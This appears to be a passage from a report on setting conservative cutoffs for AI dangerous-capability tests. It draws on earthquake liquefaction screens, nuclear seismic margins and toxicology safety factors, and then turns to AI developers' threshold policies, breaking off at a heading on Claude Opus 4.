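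To keep the overall sensitivity at 95%, two equally sensitive stages each need about 97.5%. The first stage should usually be the more sensitive one, because a false alarm there leads only to a further test. In the 100-task example, lowering the cutoff from 42 to 38 raises the chance of flagging a model at the threshold to 99.4%, so the deep test needs to catch only 95.6% of the dangerous models that reach it. But the developer then has to run the deep test on a model with a true rate of 40% about 69% of the time, instead of 38%.

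Shared errors do less damage to sensitivity in this arrangement. If both stages miss exactly the same models, the pair catches 95% of dangerous models, and if they never miss the same one, it still catches 90%. Shared false alarms are more of a problem, because if both tests flag the same harmless models, the deep test clears none of them and the false alarm rate stays at 10%.

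## How earthquake and nuclear engineers calibrate conservative screens

Earthquake engineers have a long record of ground failures to learn from, which AI developers lack. When strong shaking hits loose, waterlogged sand, the grains settle closer together and squeeze the water between them. If the water can't drain fast enough, its pressure rises until the grains barely press on one another, and the ground behaves like a liquid. Buildings sink or tilt, and even gentle slopes slide. Engineers have screened sites for this effect, called liquefaction, since the late 1960s, and they can now estimate its probability at their cutoff. Nuclear engineers have seen very few reactor parts fail in earthquakes, so they rely much more on calculation and judgment.

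### Load against resistance

To calibrate the screen, engineers plot each site from a past earthquake as a point on a graph, with the shaking load on the vertical axis and the soil's resistance on the horizontal axis. The usual measure of load is the cyclic stress ratio, which compares the sideways stress from the earthquake with the pressure holding the grains together:

CSR = 0.65 × (*a*_max / *g*) × (*σ*_v / *σ*′_v) × *r*_d

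Here *a*_max / *g* is the peak acceleration at the surface as a fraction of gravity, *σ*_v is the pressure from all the soil and water above the layer, and *σ*′_v is the part of that pressure the grains carry. The factor *r*_d accounts for soil flexing instead of moving as a rigid block, which lowers the stress at depth. The factor 0.65 converts the peak to a representative value. With a peak acceleration of 0.25 g, a total pressure 1.3 times the grain pressure and an *r*_d of 0.94, the load is about 0.20.

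Engineers measure the soil's resistance with a field test. In the standard penetration test, a crew hammers a tube into the ground and counts the blows it takes to go down one foot. In a newer test, the crew pushes a cone into the soil and records the resistance at its tip. Engineers adjust both readings for depth and silt, and scale the load to that of a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, so that they can plot sites from different earthquakes on one graph.

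Each point also has a label, liquefied or not liquefied, and *CPT and SPT Based Liquefaction Triggering Procedures* (Boulanger and Idriss, 2014) generally uses the ones the original investigators assigned. They counted a site as liquefied if they saw signs such as cracks, sideways movement or sand boils (small eruptions of sand and water), and as not liquefied if they saw no signs at the surface. Most of the liquefied sites are at the upper left of the graph, where the shaking was strong and the soil weak. A curve separates them from most of the other sites, and engineers flag any new site that plots above it.

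### From a drawn curve to a stated probability

The curve that the Berkeley engineer H. Bolton Seed and colleagues published in 1984 was the standard for about two decades. They drew it by judgment from 126 cases so that nearly all the failures fell on one side.

Seed meant the boundary to mark roughly a 10–15% chance of liquefaction, according to *Standard Penetration Test-Based Probabilistic and Deterministic Assessment of Seismic Soil Liquefaction Potential* (Cetin et al., 2004). But no calculation tied it to that figure. When Cetin and colleagues reanalysed the evidence, they found that the curve for clean sand corresponded to a chance of about 10–40%, except under very strong shaking, where data were scarce. So in places, engineers may have been accepting more than twice the risk that Seed intended, and they could not have known this from the curve alone.

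Cetin and colleagues first checked the data and dropped 36 of Seed's 126 cases, often because they couldn't obtain the drilling records or establish how hard the ground had shaken. One case was a point from another researcher's chart, not a site. After reviewing about 450 old and new cases, they kept 201, of which 109 had liquefied, 89 had not and 3 were marginal.

They then estimated how the chance of liquefaction changes with load and resistance, allowing for measurement errors at each site. For clean sand under one atmosphere of grain pressure in a magnitude 7.5 earthquake, their formula simplifies to

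*P* = Φ[(42.65 + 13.32 ln CSR − *N*) / 2.70],

where *N* is the adjusted blow count and Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. At the load of 0.20 worked out above, it gives:

| Blows per foot | Chance of liquefaction |
|---|---|
| 18 | 88% |
| 21 | 53% |
| 24 | 15% |
| 27 | 1.6% |

Cetin and colleagues set their design curve at a 15% probability of liquefaction, which at this load means 24 blows. The 50% curve would be at about 21 blows, so the safety margin is roughly three blows.

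Boulanger and Idriss ran similar regressions, first for blow counts in *Probabilistic Standard Penetration Test–Based Liquefaction–Triggering Procedure* (2012), and then for the cone test in their 2014 report. Their cone-test design curve is one standard deviation below the best-estimate curve, where the probability of liquefaction is about 16%. It flags a soil at 82% of the load at which liquefaction would be as likely as not. Only five liquefied sites fall below the curve, three of them almost on it, while 32 sites that didn't liquefy lie above it, as expected from a screen designed to avoid misses even if it raises more false alarms.

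### What the 15% refers to

The 15% is the chance that a site will liquefy if its load and resistance place it exactly on the curve. It is neither the screen's miss rate nor the average chance of liquefaction among flagged sites. For an AI screen, the equivalent is the chance that a model scoring exactly at the cutoff is dangerous.

Under the cost rule from the previous section, a 15% cutoff makes sense if a miss is about 5.7 times (0.85/0.15) as bad as a false alarm. That ratio may be reasonable for a warehouse, where a false alarm means paying to strengthen ground that would have held, but it seems low for a large dam above a town. Engineers can use a lower cutoff for the dam because the regression also gives curves for other probabilities.

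The figure also assumes that the engineer knows the load and resistance exactly, so it covers only what Boulanger and Idriss call "model uncertainty". They expect uncertainty about a site's soil and future shaking to be much larger in most situations. Suppose an engineer predicts the shaking from a standard formula, with a standard deviation of about 0.5 in the logarithm of the load. A site whose best-estimate load falls on the 16% curve then has more than a one-in-three chance of liquefying in that earthquake, even if its resistance is known exactly. Boulanger and Idriss recommend accounting for these uncertainties separately, and they think studying the site and its earthquake hazard usually matters more than refining the curve.

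### Missing survivors and hidden failures

After an earthquake, investigators tend to drill where the ground has liquefied. Liquefied sites are therefore overrepresented in the data, and a regression that doesn't correct for this will overstate the chance of liquefaction. The standard correction weights each liquefied site by the true share of liquefied sites divided by their share in the sample, and weights each of the other sites by the corresponding ratio for their group.

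Nobody knows the true share, however. The experts Cetin and colleagues consulted most often advised counting a site that survived 1.5 to 2 times as heavily as one that liquefied. Cetin and colleagues also estimated the best-fitting ratio by regression and got about 1.5. They gave each liquefied site a weight of 0.8 and each survivor a weight of 1.2. Multiplying only the survivors by 1.5 would have overstated the size of the dataset and the certainty of the curve.

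With these weights, the 109 failures and 89 survivors count as about 87 and 107, so the share of failures falls from 55% to 45%. (Cetin and colleagues describe the original imbalance as roughly two to one, which doesn't match their own table.) The correction raises the curve, so the screen flags fewer sites. Without it, a site on the "15%" curve would have had a smaller chance of liquefying than the label indicated, and part of the safety margin would have come from investigators' choice of where to drill. An AI developer that calibrated its tests only on models that had already caused alarm would have the same problem.

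The choice of ratio has a modest effect. When Boulanger and Idriss tried ratios of 1 and 2 instead of 1.5, their best-estimate curve moved down or up by about 10%.

Undetected liquefaction biases the record in the other direction. Sand can liquefy deep underground, beneath a thick firm layer, without leaving a trace at the surface. Boulanger and Idriss describe California farmland where a thick layer of silt might have masked liquefaction in the sand below during the 1989 Loma Prieta earthquake. If investigators record such a site as one that did not liquefy, it enters the regression as evidence that weak soil can withstand strong shaking.

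Boulanger and Idriss set a minimum probability that the regression could assign to any recorded outcome, so that a few such sites would not dominate the result. For clean sand, raising this minimum from zero to 5% lowered the best-estimate curve by only about 4%, but it cut the estimated standard deviation of the model error from more than 0.4 to between 0 and 0.13.

The standard deviation determines what probability of liquefaction the design curve represents. Boulanger and Idriss chose 0.20, partly by judgment, because calculations with the most realistic inputs often gave values that seemed too close to zero. If their best-estimate curve is right, the same design curve represents a 25% chance of liquefaction if the true standard deviation is 0.30, and about a 2% chance if it is 0.10. So even with many observed failures, engineers know where to draw the curve much better than they know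 what probability it represents.

### Using the curve as it was calibrated

Seed's 1984 curve relied on older values of *r*_d that were generally too high at the depths that mattered most, so the loads in his case histories were typically about 5–15% too high. This did little harm while engineers used the same values for new sites, because the error raised both the curve and the loads they compared with it.

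On major projects such as dams, though, engineers often calculated the load directly. The results were more accurate but also lower, so engineers who compared them with a curve that was too high could pass sites they should have flagged. Boulanger and Idriss therefore advise engineers to use a curve only with the full set of formulas it was derived from.

Even the data behind the calibration can change. The original investigators assumed a peak acceleration of 0.15 g for five sites from the 1975 Haicheng earthquake in China. Boulanger and Idriss doubled it to 0.3 g after consulting newer maps of the shaking. They could recalculate those points because they had kept each site's inputs along with its plotted position.

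### The seismic margin of a reactor part

Reactor engineers have too few failed cooling pumps to plot, so they estimate a part's fragility, its chance of failure at each level of ground shaking. They summarise it with the HCLPF ("high confidence of low probability of failure") capacity, the ground motion at which they are 95% confident that the chance of failure is below 5%. In the mid-1980s, an expert panel working for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission based a method for assessing whole plants on this measure.

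The formula is

HCLPF = *A*_m · exp[−1.645(*β*_R + *β*_U)].

*A*_m is the median capacity, the peak ground acceleration at which the part is as likely to fail as not. *β*_R measures randomness, such as the differences between earthquakes with the same peak acceleration. *β*_U measures the engineers' uncertainty about the median, which can come from not knowing the exact strength of a weld. Both are standard deviations of the logarithm of capacity. The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% in one tail of a normal distribution.

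For a part with a median capacity of 0.9 g, a *β*_R of 0.25 and a *β*_U of 0.35, the chance of failure would fall to 5% at 0.9 × exp(−1.645 × 0.25), or about 0.60 g, if the median were exactly right. But the median might be too high, and allowing for this with 95% confidence means multiplying by exp(−1.645 × 0.35), or 0.56. This gives an HCLPF capacity of about 0.34 g. The safety margin between this and the median is a factor of 2.7.

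In the definition, the 5% is the chance of failure at a given level of shaking, and the 95% is the engineers' confidence in their estimate of that chance. At 0.34 g, the 5% is a deliberately pessimistic estimate of the part's chance of failure. The best estimate is about 1 in 25,000, and the average over all the uncertainty is about 1%.

Separating the two *β*s also shows how much research could raise the HCLPF capacity. If tests on the part halved *β*_U to 0.175 without changing the median, its HCLPF capacity would rise to 0.45 g, although the part would be no stronger. The tests could not reduce *β*_R, because earthquakes would still differ from one another.

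The 95/95 criterion in the previous section needed at least 59 cases, but the HCLPF formula has no minimum sample size. It uses an assumed distribution and engineers' estimates of the *β*s in place of data on failures. Those estimates draw on laboratory tests, including shaking-table tests, and on how similar equipment in ordinary power stations and factories has performed in earthquakes. This method is probably the closest precedent for AI, where failures are also scarce. But the 95% depends on how accurately the engineers estimate their own ignorance. If *β*_U should have been 0.50 instead of 0.35, the HCLPF capacity is 0.26 g, not 0.34 g.

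In a seismic margin review, engineers choose an earthquake stronger than the one the plant was designed for, often with a peak acceleration of 0.3 g. They set aside parts that are clearly strong enough and calculate the HCLPF (high confidence of low probability of failure) capacity of the rest. They then assign each safety function the capacity of its weakest part if it needs every part, or of its strongest backup if any one backup would do.

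### Conservatism that a reviewer can check

The conservative deterministic failure margin method gives roughly the same capacity without asking anyone to estimate a *β*. The Electric Power Research Institute, a research body that American utilities fund, published it in 1988. It prescribes how cautious the analyst must be with each input. The main rules are:

| Input | What the analyst uses |
|---|---|
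| Shape of the ground motion | A level that motions of that size would stay below 84% of the time |
| Damping (how fast vibrations die away) | A slightly cautious estimate of the median |
| Model of the structure | The best estimate, with some variation in its vibration frequency |
| Strength of materials | The minimum in the building code, or a value that 95% of test samples exceed |
| Strength equations | The code's equations, or a value that 84% of test results exceed if the code is clearly too cautious |
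| Ability to bend without breaking | A modest credit, and none for brittle failures |

With these inputs, the rest is an ordinary strength calculation. Suppose a pump support can carry 100 units of force, and everyday loads use up 30. An earthquake of 0.3 g would add 75, but the support bends before it breaks, so the analyst may count only 80% of that, or 60. The support can take 70/60 of this earthquake, which makes its capacity about 0.35 g. (The forces are invented.)

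Engineers set some inputs close to their median because cautious choices compound, and being cautious on every input can produce a very large margin unintentionally. Suppose capacity depends on three independent factors, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 in its logarithm. If the analyst sets each factor at its 5th percentile, the chance that the true capacity is below the calculated one is about 0.2%, or 1 in 450.

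The method's main advantage is that someone else can audit it. A reviewer can go down the list and check whether the analyst used the code minimum for the steel or gave a brittle part credit for bending. An expert's *β*_U of 0.35 is much harder to dispute, since 0.30 or 0.40 might be just as defensible. The drawback is that the calculation doesn't produce a probability. Its connection to the 95% and the 5% depends on comparisons with full fragility analyses, and an analyst can't assume those comparisons hold for an unfamiliar kind of part.

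AI developers could adopt the format well before they have the probabilities. They could fix in advance how many attempts a model gets at each task, which tools it may use and how to score a refusal, and state how cautious each choice is.

### When a calibration carries over

Both methods depend on conditions that soil and steel mostly meet and AI models may not:

- **Observed failures.** Someone has to have seen the hazard occur and be able to distinguish it from safe cases. Liquefaction researchers have over a hundred failures, though some labels are probably wrong. Reactor engineers have few failures in reactors, but they can break similar parts in a laboratory.
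- **A stable physical process.** The relation between the reading and the hazard has to stay the same. Around Christchurch in New Zealand, some sites liquefied three or four times in the earthquakes of 2010 and 2011, and tests before and after some of these events showed no significant change in penetration resistance. An update of Cetin and colleagues' work, *SPT-based probabilistic and deterministic assessment of seismic soil liquefaction triggering hazard* (2018), left the curves essentially unchanged below 15 blows per foot and moved them only slightly above that.
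- **New cases within the range of the old ones.** Boulanger and Idriss have no cone-test cases with an average critical depth beyond 12 metres. The National Academies' *State of the Art and Practice in the Assessment of Earthquake-Induced Soil Liquefaction and Its Consequences* (2021) notes that a large share of the data comes from earthquakes of magnitude 6.9 to 7.6, and that purely statistical adjustments for other magnitudes can be questionable. Outside the range, engineers lean on laboratory tests and soil mechanics, which give them some basis for extrapolating.
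- **The same measurement throughout.** As the trouble with *r*_d showed, a more accurate reading can make a screen less safe if the curve was fitted to the old one.
- **A hazard that does not respond to the test.** Sand doesn't become denser because an engineer is about to measure it, and earthquakes don't seek out the sites that only just passed. A landowner could keep drilling until a favourable reading turned up, but the ground would be just as likely to liquefy.

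## Choosing how much conservatism to add

Toxicologists, like reactor engineers, can end up with a much larger safety margin than they intended if they choose a cautious value for every input. They set limits for thousands of chemicals, mostly from animal experiments, and they and their critics have argued since the 1980s about how cautious those limits should be.

### Safety factors in toxicology

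Toxicologists traditionally start from a dose that did animals no visible harm, then divide it to allow for what they don't know. In 1954, Arnold Lehman and Garth Fitzhugh of the US Food and Drug Administration proposed dividing by 100. Toxicologists now usually explain the 100 as a factor of 10 in case people are more sensitive than the animals, and another 10 because some people are more sensitive than others. If rats tolerate 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for people is 0.5 milligrams per kilogram.

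These uncertainty factors are simple, but nobody derived them from a stated probability. Toxicologists can also add factors of up to 10 if the study was short, if even the lowest dose did harm, or if important studies are missing. Five factors of 10 would multiply to 100,000. A 2002 review for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) recommended a ceiling of 3,000. It also advised against setting any value when four or more areas of uncertainty each needed the full factor of 10, because the evidence would be too thin to support one.

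The traditional starting dose also rewards weak experiments, because a small study is less likely to detect harm and so tends to give a higher "safe" dose. Toxicologists avoid this by using a benchmark dose. They fit a curve to the results, estimate the dose that would harm, say, 10% of the animals, and use the lower confidence bound on that dose.

Suppose 10 of 50 rats develop tumours at a dose of 100 milligrams, and none do without the chemical. If risk rises almost in proportion to dose at low doses, the benchmark dose is about 47 milligrams and its lower 95% bound is about 28. If 40 of 200 rats developed tumours, the benchmark dose would be the same, but the lower bound would rise to about 36. A company can therefore earn a higher limit by running a larger study. (The figures are invented.)

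For chemicals that nobody has tested, regulators can use the threshold of toxicological concern, an intake so low that harm is unlikely. In 1996, Ian Munro and colleagues collected no-effect doses for 613 chemicals and sorted the chemicals into three classes by structure. They then divided the 5th-percentile dose in each class by 100. For the most suspect class, the result is a threshold of 90 micrograms a day for a person weighing 60 kilograms.

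This is probably toxicology's closest equivalent to an AI screen, since it lets regulators set a chemical aside without a full study. But it relies on measurements of hundreds of other chemicals, and on the new chemical resembling them.

### How cautious choices multiply

To estimate a cancer risk, analysts multiply several uncertain quantities, such as how much of a chemical a factory emits, how much of it people breathe in and how potent it is. *The Perils of Prudence* (Nichols and Zeckhauser, 1986) points out that setting each of five factors at twice its expected value makes the estimate 32 times too high.

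The same thing happens with percentiles. Suppose three independent quantities are each lognormal, meaning that the logarithm follows a bell curve, and that the standard deviation of each logarithm is 1. Each quantity's 95th percentile is then e^1.645, or about 5.2, times its median. Multiplying the three 95th percentiles gives about 139 times the median of the product. But the three quantities are unlikely to all be high at once. The standard deviation of the product's logarithm is √3, not 3, so the product's true 95th percentile is only e^(1.645 × √3), or about 17, times its median.

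| Quantities, each set at its 95th percentile | Resulting estimate, relative to the median | True 95th percentile, relative to the median | Chance that the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 1 in 20 |
| 3 | 139 | 17 | 1 in 450 |
| 5 | 3,730 | 40 | 1 in 8,500 |

Setting each of three quantities at its 95th percentile puts the combined estimate near the 99.8th, even if the analyst didn't intend to be that conservative. That percentile is the same for any *σ* shared by all three quantities, but the excess margin grows with *σ*. The stacked margin is 1.5 times as large as the one needed for 95% in the reactor example, where *σ* is 0.2, and 8 times as large here. To reach the 95th percentile overall, the analyst should set each quantity at about its 83rd.

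Some critics of the EPA overstated the problem with stacking by multiplying the 5% chances together, which for five quantities gives odds of 1 in 3 million. Finkel explained the mistake in *Is Risk Assessment Really Too Conservative?* (1989). Those odds cover only the cases in which all five values are too low, but a single value that is far too low can make the whole estimate too low.

### Are cautious estimates really too high?

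Nichols and Zeckhauser's main complaint was that hidden caution distorts priorities. Suppose chemical A is twice as dangerous as chemical B, but analysts overstate A's risk twofold and B's tenfold. B will look two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who trusts the estimates will restrict the wrong chemical. The least understood risks tend to be overstated the most, because analysts have the most room to assume the worst about them.

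Uneven conservatism nearly affected a decision in 1985, when the EPA tightened its limit on lead in petrol. Critics warned that refiners would replace the lead with benzene, which causes cancer. Analysts had estimated benzene's risk by extrapolating from doses more than 1,000 times higher than people normally encounter. For lead, they had counted only effects documented at exposures close to existing levels, and had counted heart disease only in white men aged 40 to 59. The limit survived partly because even the inflated estimate for benzene was fewer than four cancer cases a year from service stations, compared with perhaps 5,000 deaths a year from lead.

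Nichols and Zeckhauser wanted regulators to use the expected value instead. If scientists think there is a 90% chance that a risk is 1 in 100,000 and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 10,000, the expected risk is 1.9 in 100,000, about a fifth of the cautious figure. A society that especially fears cancer can spend more to prevent each case without overstating the number of cases.

Finkel accepted that uneven caution makes risks hard to compare. But he doubted that the estimates were too high overall, partly because standard cancer estimates treated everyone as equally susceptible. He thought it plausible that 5% of people were about 25 times as susceptible as the average person. If sensitivity to other kinds of harm varied that much, the usual factor of 10 for individual differences would cover only about 88% of people.

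Analysts also left out some hazards. They often considered the contaminated water people drink but not the vapour they inhale in the shower, which can be the larger exposure. Even the assumption that risk is proportional to dose, which critics saw as extremely cautious, could underestimate risk. For vinyl chloride, extrapolating from high doses gave a potency one-ninth of that obtained by extrapolating from low doses.

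Finkel also made a mathematical argument: when uncertainty is large, a few very bad possibilities pull the mean far above the median. If each of three quantities could plausibly be 100 times higher or lower than its best estimate, the mean of their product is about 2,800 times its median, while the 95th percentile is only about 700 times the median. An estimate that is 95% likely to be high enough would then understate the expected harm by a factor of four. Nichols and Zeckhauser's own remedy could therefore require more caution than a 95% rule when very little is known, as is arguably the case with AI.

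The evidence on who was right about chemicals was mixed. Finkel cited a comparison of 23 substances in which animal and human data gave roughly the same potency estimates on average. But he expected critics to object that the comparison left out chemicals that cause cancer in rodents and have no known effect on people. Earthquake engineers had a similar difficulty with sites that survived. Nichols and Zeckhauser have the better case against hidden caution, since even Finkel wanted analysts to show the full range of uncertainty and choose the level of caution openly.

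### Default assumptions

When the evidence doesn't settle a question, EPA analysts use a default assumption, such as that a chemical's cancer risk is proportional to the dose even at very low doses. In 1994, a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed this practice. *Strategies for Improving Risk Assessment*, part of the committee's report, endorsed defaults because without them analysts might pick whichever model gave the politically convenient answer. The committee also wanted the EPA to adopt principles for choosing defaults and departing from them, but couldn't agree on what they should be. It concluded that the choice was ultimately a matter of policy.

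Two appendices set out the disagreement. In the National Academies' *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*, Finkel proposed that the EPA start with the most cautious assumption that scientists find plausible. The EPA would switch to a less cautious assumption only when knowledgeable scientists generally agreed that the old one was no longer plausible.

Replying to Finkel in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*, Roger McClellan and Warner North accepted cautious defaults but thought his test for leaving them was too strict and would discourage the research that might replace them. They cited formaldehyde, for which the upper bound on the cancer risk at one part per million fell from 1.6% to 0.033% as scientists measured how much of it reached the relevant tissue, first in rats and then in monkeys. If regulators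 had been required to keep the older assumption for as long as it remained plausible, they might have kept using a figure almost 50 times higher.

A later National Academies report, *Science and Decisions* (2009), recommended replacing a default when an alternative is "clearly superior", meaning clearly more plausible. It also warned about unwritten defaults. The most serious was the habit of leaving chemicals with too little data out of risk assessments, which in practice treated them as harmless.

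AI developers use defaults too. Google's default of requiring a rule-out is cautious, although "reasonable confidence" is a vague test for departing from that default. The habit of leaving out what nobody has measured is probably more dangerous. If a developer tests a model's knowledge of viruses but not of toxins, a clean result can easily turn into a general claim that the model is safe in biology.

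### The value judgment in a test result

The argument over defaults involves a philosophical problem known as inductive risk, the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In his 1953 essay *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist must decide when it is strong enough to accept one. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more confidence that a drug did not contain a lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects.

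Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept hypotheses and can instead report probabilities, leaving the decision to others. McClellan and North similarly wanted analysts to describe the range of possible risks and the officials responsible for the decision to choose how cautious to be.

Rudner had anticipated the objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 5% has still accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 5%. Heather Douglas extended the argument to the earlier stages of research in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In one of her examples, a study of rats exposed to dioxin, different pathologists counted different numbers of tumours on the same liver slides. A pathologist has to decide how to classify a borderline slide, and counting it as cancer makes a false alarm more likely and a miss less likely.

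A grader faces the same choice when a model's laboratory protocol has one wrong temperature. If the grader gives full credit, the developer is more likely to flag the model. The final decision-maker sees only the total score and can't undo hundreds of such choices. Jeffrey's division of labour is still worth aiming for, but it works only if someone fixes the marking rules in advance, including how to treat doubtful answers.

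Finkel applied the reasoning of the cost rule to summary figures and concluded that even a "best estimate" reflects a value judgment, because an analyst who reports the median treats an underestimate and an overestimate as equally bad.

### Where caution enters an AI test

An AI developer can be cautious at six points, and different people may make the choice at each.

| Step | Example of a cautious choice |
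|---|---|
| Threat model | Assume that a novice needs help with only one difficult step |
| Task difficulty | Use tasks easier than the real work they stand for |
| Elicitation | Count a task as solved if any of many attempts succeeds |
| Scoring | Give full credit for partly correct answers |
| Statistical bound | Compare the upper end of the score's interval with the cutoff |
| Cutoff | Lower the cutoff to leave extra room |

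In the 100-task example, luck in the choice of tasks gave the score a standard deviation of about 5 points, and allowing for it moved the cutoff from 50 to 42. Suppose the threat model, the task difficulty, the elicitation and the scoring each add an independent error of the same size. If the developer allows for each of the five errors separately at the 95% level, it subtracts about 8 points five times, and the cutoff falls to about 9. If it combines the errors first and allows for the total at the same 95% level, it subtracts about 18 points once, and the cutoff is about 32. A model that scores 20 would be flagged under the first cutoff but not the second.

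But the errors may not be independent. A team with no virologist might choose the wrong threat model, write unsuitable tasks and fail to notice that the model could do better with a different prompt. If the five errors had a correlation of 0.3, the combined margin would have to be about 27 points. If they always occurred together, it would have to be the full stacked margin of 41 points. A developer that doesn't know the correlation should choose something between the margin for independent errors and the stacked margin, and write down why.

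The usual alternative to caution at every step is to make best estimates and add one explicit margin at the end. Outsiders can then see how much caution the developer added, and a regulator who disagrees can change that number. A single margin also makes tests for different dangers easier to compare. If a developer makes five cautious choices in its biology test and only one in its cybersecurity test, it could repeat the mistake with chemicals A and B.

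In a 1994 appendix, Finkel raised a serious objection to a standard margin: regulators who multiply every best estimate by the same safety factor will be far too cautious where knowledge is good and not cautious enough where it is poor. For AI, a flat 10-point margin would be too large for a well-studied test and too small for a new one. The margin has to be based on the spread of plausible results, so someone still has to estimate how bad things could be at each step. That takes more effort than choosing a round number, and for the threat model it depends almost entirely on expert judgment.

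Developers also shouldn't count good elicitation as part of their safety margin. Removing refusals and providing suitable tools only corrects a known bias towards low scores, because a skilled user could draw out the same abilities. Counting a task as solved after one success in 1,000 attempts does add to the margin, unless an attacker could also make 1,000 attempts and recognise the one that worked.

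For most developers, the best approach is probably to estimate each step as accurately as possible, combine the uncertainties and apply one margin at the cutoff. If combining them is too hard, the developer can instead use a mildly cautious value for each step. With five independent errors of equal size, setting each at about its 77th percentile puts the total at about its 95th. Reviewers can check these values the same way they would check the reactor engineers' list of prescribed inputs. Any allowance for progress between tests should be listed separately.

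### What false alarms cost

How much caution is worthwhile depends on what happens after a flag. Both sides of the 1994 dispute accepted simple, cautious estimates for screening. They disagreed mainly about later decisions, where a cautious estimate might lead to expensive controls. Similarly, a very cautious first test makes less sense for an AI developer if a flag automatically delays a release by six months.

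A delay can itself do harm. Sunstein (2003) argues in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* that a strong demand for precaution gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk. Holding back a biology model to keep it from attackers also keeps it from people developing vaccines. Safeguards added after a false alarm may also block legitimate researchers who ask about pathogens.

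These losses are easy to overlook. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the FDA gives too much weight to the harm from drugs it approves compared with the harm from delaying or rejecting drugs. This is partly due to fear of blame. A patient hurt by an approved drug can trace the injury to the approval, but someone whom a delayed drug would have helped may never know it.

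False alarms can also make people take warnings less seriously, which Nichols and Zeckhauser compared to crying wolf. Officials who know that analysts inflate their estimates may discount them and rely instead on whatever seems affordable or politically convenient. In the earlier population of 1,000 models, lowering the cutoff to 50 caught one more dangerous model but nearly doubled the number of flags. If the extra work led reviewers to clear two dangerous models by mistake, the lower cutoff would have caused more misses than it prevented.

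Excessive caution can also discourage testing. Finkel noted that if a regulator always uses the animal study with the worst result, a company has almost no reason to pay for another, since a new study can only make the chemical look more dangerous. An AI developer that must report its model's highest score on any test has the same incentive to stop testing early. Using the lower bound on a benchmark dose works better because more data can lead to a less restrictive limit. A rule that narrowed the safety margin after more thorough testing would give AI developers a similar reason to keep testing, provided they couldn't discard unfavourable results.

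### Who should choose

A company's false alarms cause it delays and lost sales, while most of the harm from a miss would fall on other people, so a company left to itself may choose too little caution. A regulator may choose too much if it fears blame for visible harm more than blame for lost benefits, as Viscusi and Zeckhauser say the FDA does.

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked experts who should set AI thresholds. They invited 379 people in autumn 2024, and 166 took part, many of them from an OECD expert network. Participants rated statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree).

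| Who should set thresholds | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Panels of governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies for now, governments later | −1.03 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |

Participants were especially worried about conflicts of interest in setting thresholds (1.54) and about companies playing down risks to stay below them (1.44). They wanted input from academic institutions (1.43) more than from the general public (0.66), and some doubted that the public had enough technical knowledge to contribute. They agreed that thresholds should account for uncertainty (1.38) but were less sure that they should be numerical (0.62).

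The survey is two years old and measured the opinions of people who already work on AI, so it can't establish that panels would choose well. Broad panels might be slow or settle on a compromise that nobody can justify. Still, the experts' preference makes sense if the choice of margin is partly a value judgment. Virologists and statisticians know more than other people about how a test score relates to danger, but they have no special authority to decide how many delayed medicines to accept to avoid one catastrophe.

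A panel could therefore decide how much worse a miss is than a false alarm, and technical staff could then calculate the cutoff. The panel would also need to approve the threat model and the scoring rules, because a company could otherwise accept a strict ratio and offset it by choosing harder tasks. Schuett and colleagues found strong support for letting outsiders verify thresholds. That statement had the highest average rating of all 98 (1.56).

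## The thresholds AI developers use and what happened when models came near them

For now, each developer sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has reached them. Anthropic and OpenAI have both put strong safeguards on models that they could not show to be dangerous, and Google DeepMind has investigated several models that reached its alert thresholds. All three have had to rely on judgment more than their early policies suggested, mostly because models became too capable for the tests to measure well.

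### Anthropic's early rules

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, had a numerical safety margin. The tests were supposed to flag a model while it would still need six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous level. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024. In its online history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this margin, because it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It had relied on observation and rough forecasts instead.

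The 2024 revision also ended the use of tests fixed in advance. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) explains that such tests could miss new risks or be much more cautious than the real threshold required. The most accurate tests also changed too often for the board to approve each one. METR advised that year that first thresholds be set very conservatively. This causes few problems while models are far below the thresholds, but a very cautious cutoff soon flags every new model, and the developer then needs another way to tell harmless models from dangerous ones.

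Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which is no longer in force, began with a quick screen. A model needed a full assessment if it had at least four times the effective compute of the last fully assessed model, or if six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques had accumulated. Anthropic set the second condition in months because it had no good measure of how much those techniques added. A model that met neither condition needed no further testing.

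In a full assessment, Anthropic had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a capability threshold, even if a moderately resourced group tried to improve it. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to treat the model as over the threshold, add stronger safeguards, and check that the model was still below the next threshold up. Anthropic expected that there might be a long period when it could neither show that models were close to the threshold nor rule out that they had reached it.

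Anthropic's capability threshold for AI research was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. This is difficult to test, so Anthropic instead tested whether a model could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model that can't do these tasks almost certainly can't do the whole job, but passing the test was much weaker evidence that a model had reached the threshold. If a model passed, Anthropic had to start testing for the threshold itself and aim to have stronger security almost ready.

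This stopped working as models mastered the easier tasks. By February 2026, when it assessed Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic was finding it increasingly difficult to rule out that a model had reached the research threshold, and the assessments this required were more subjective than it wanted.

### Claude Opus 4

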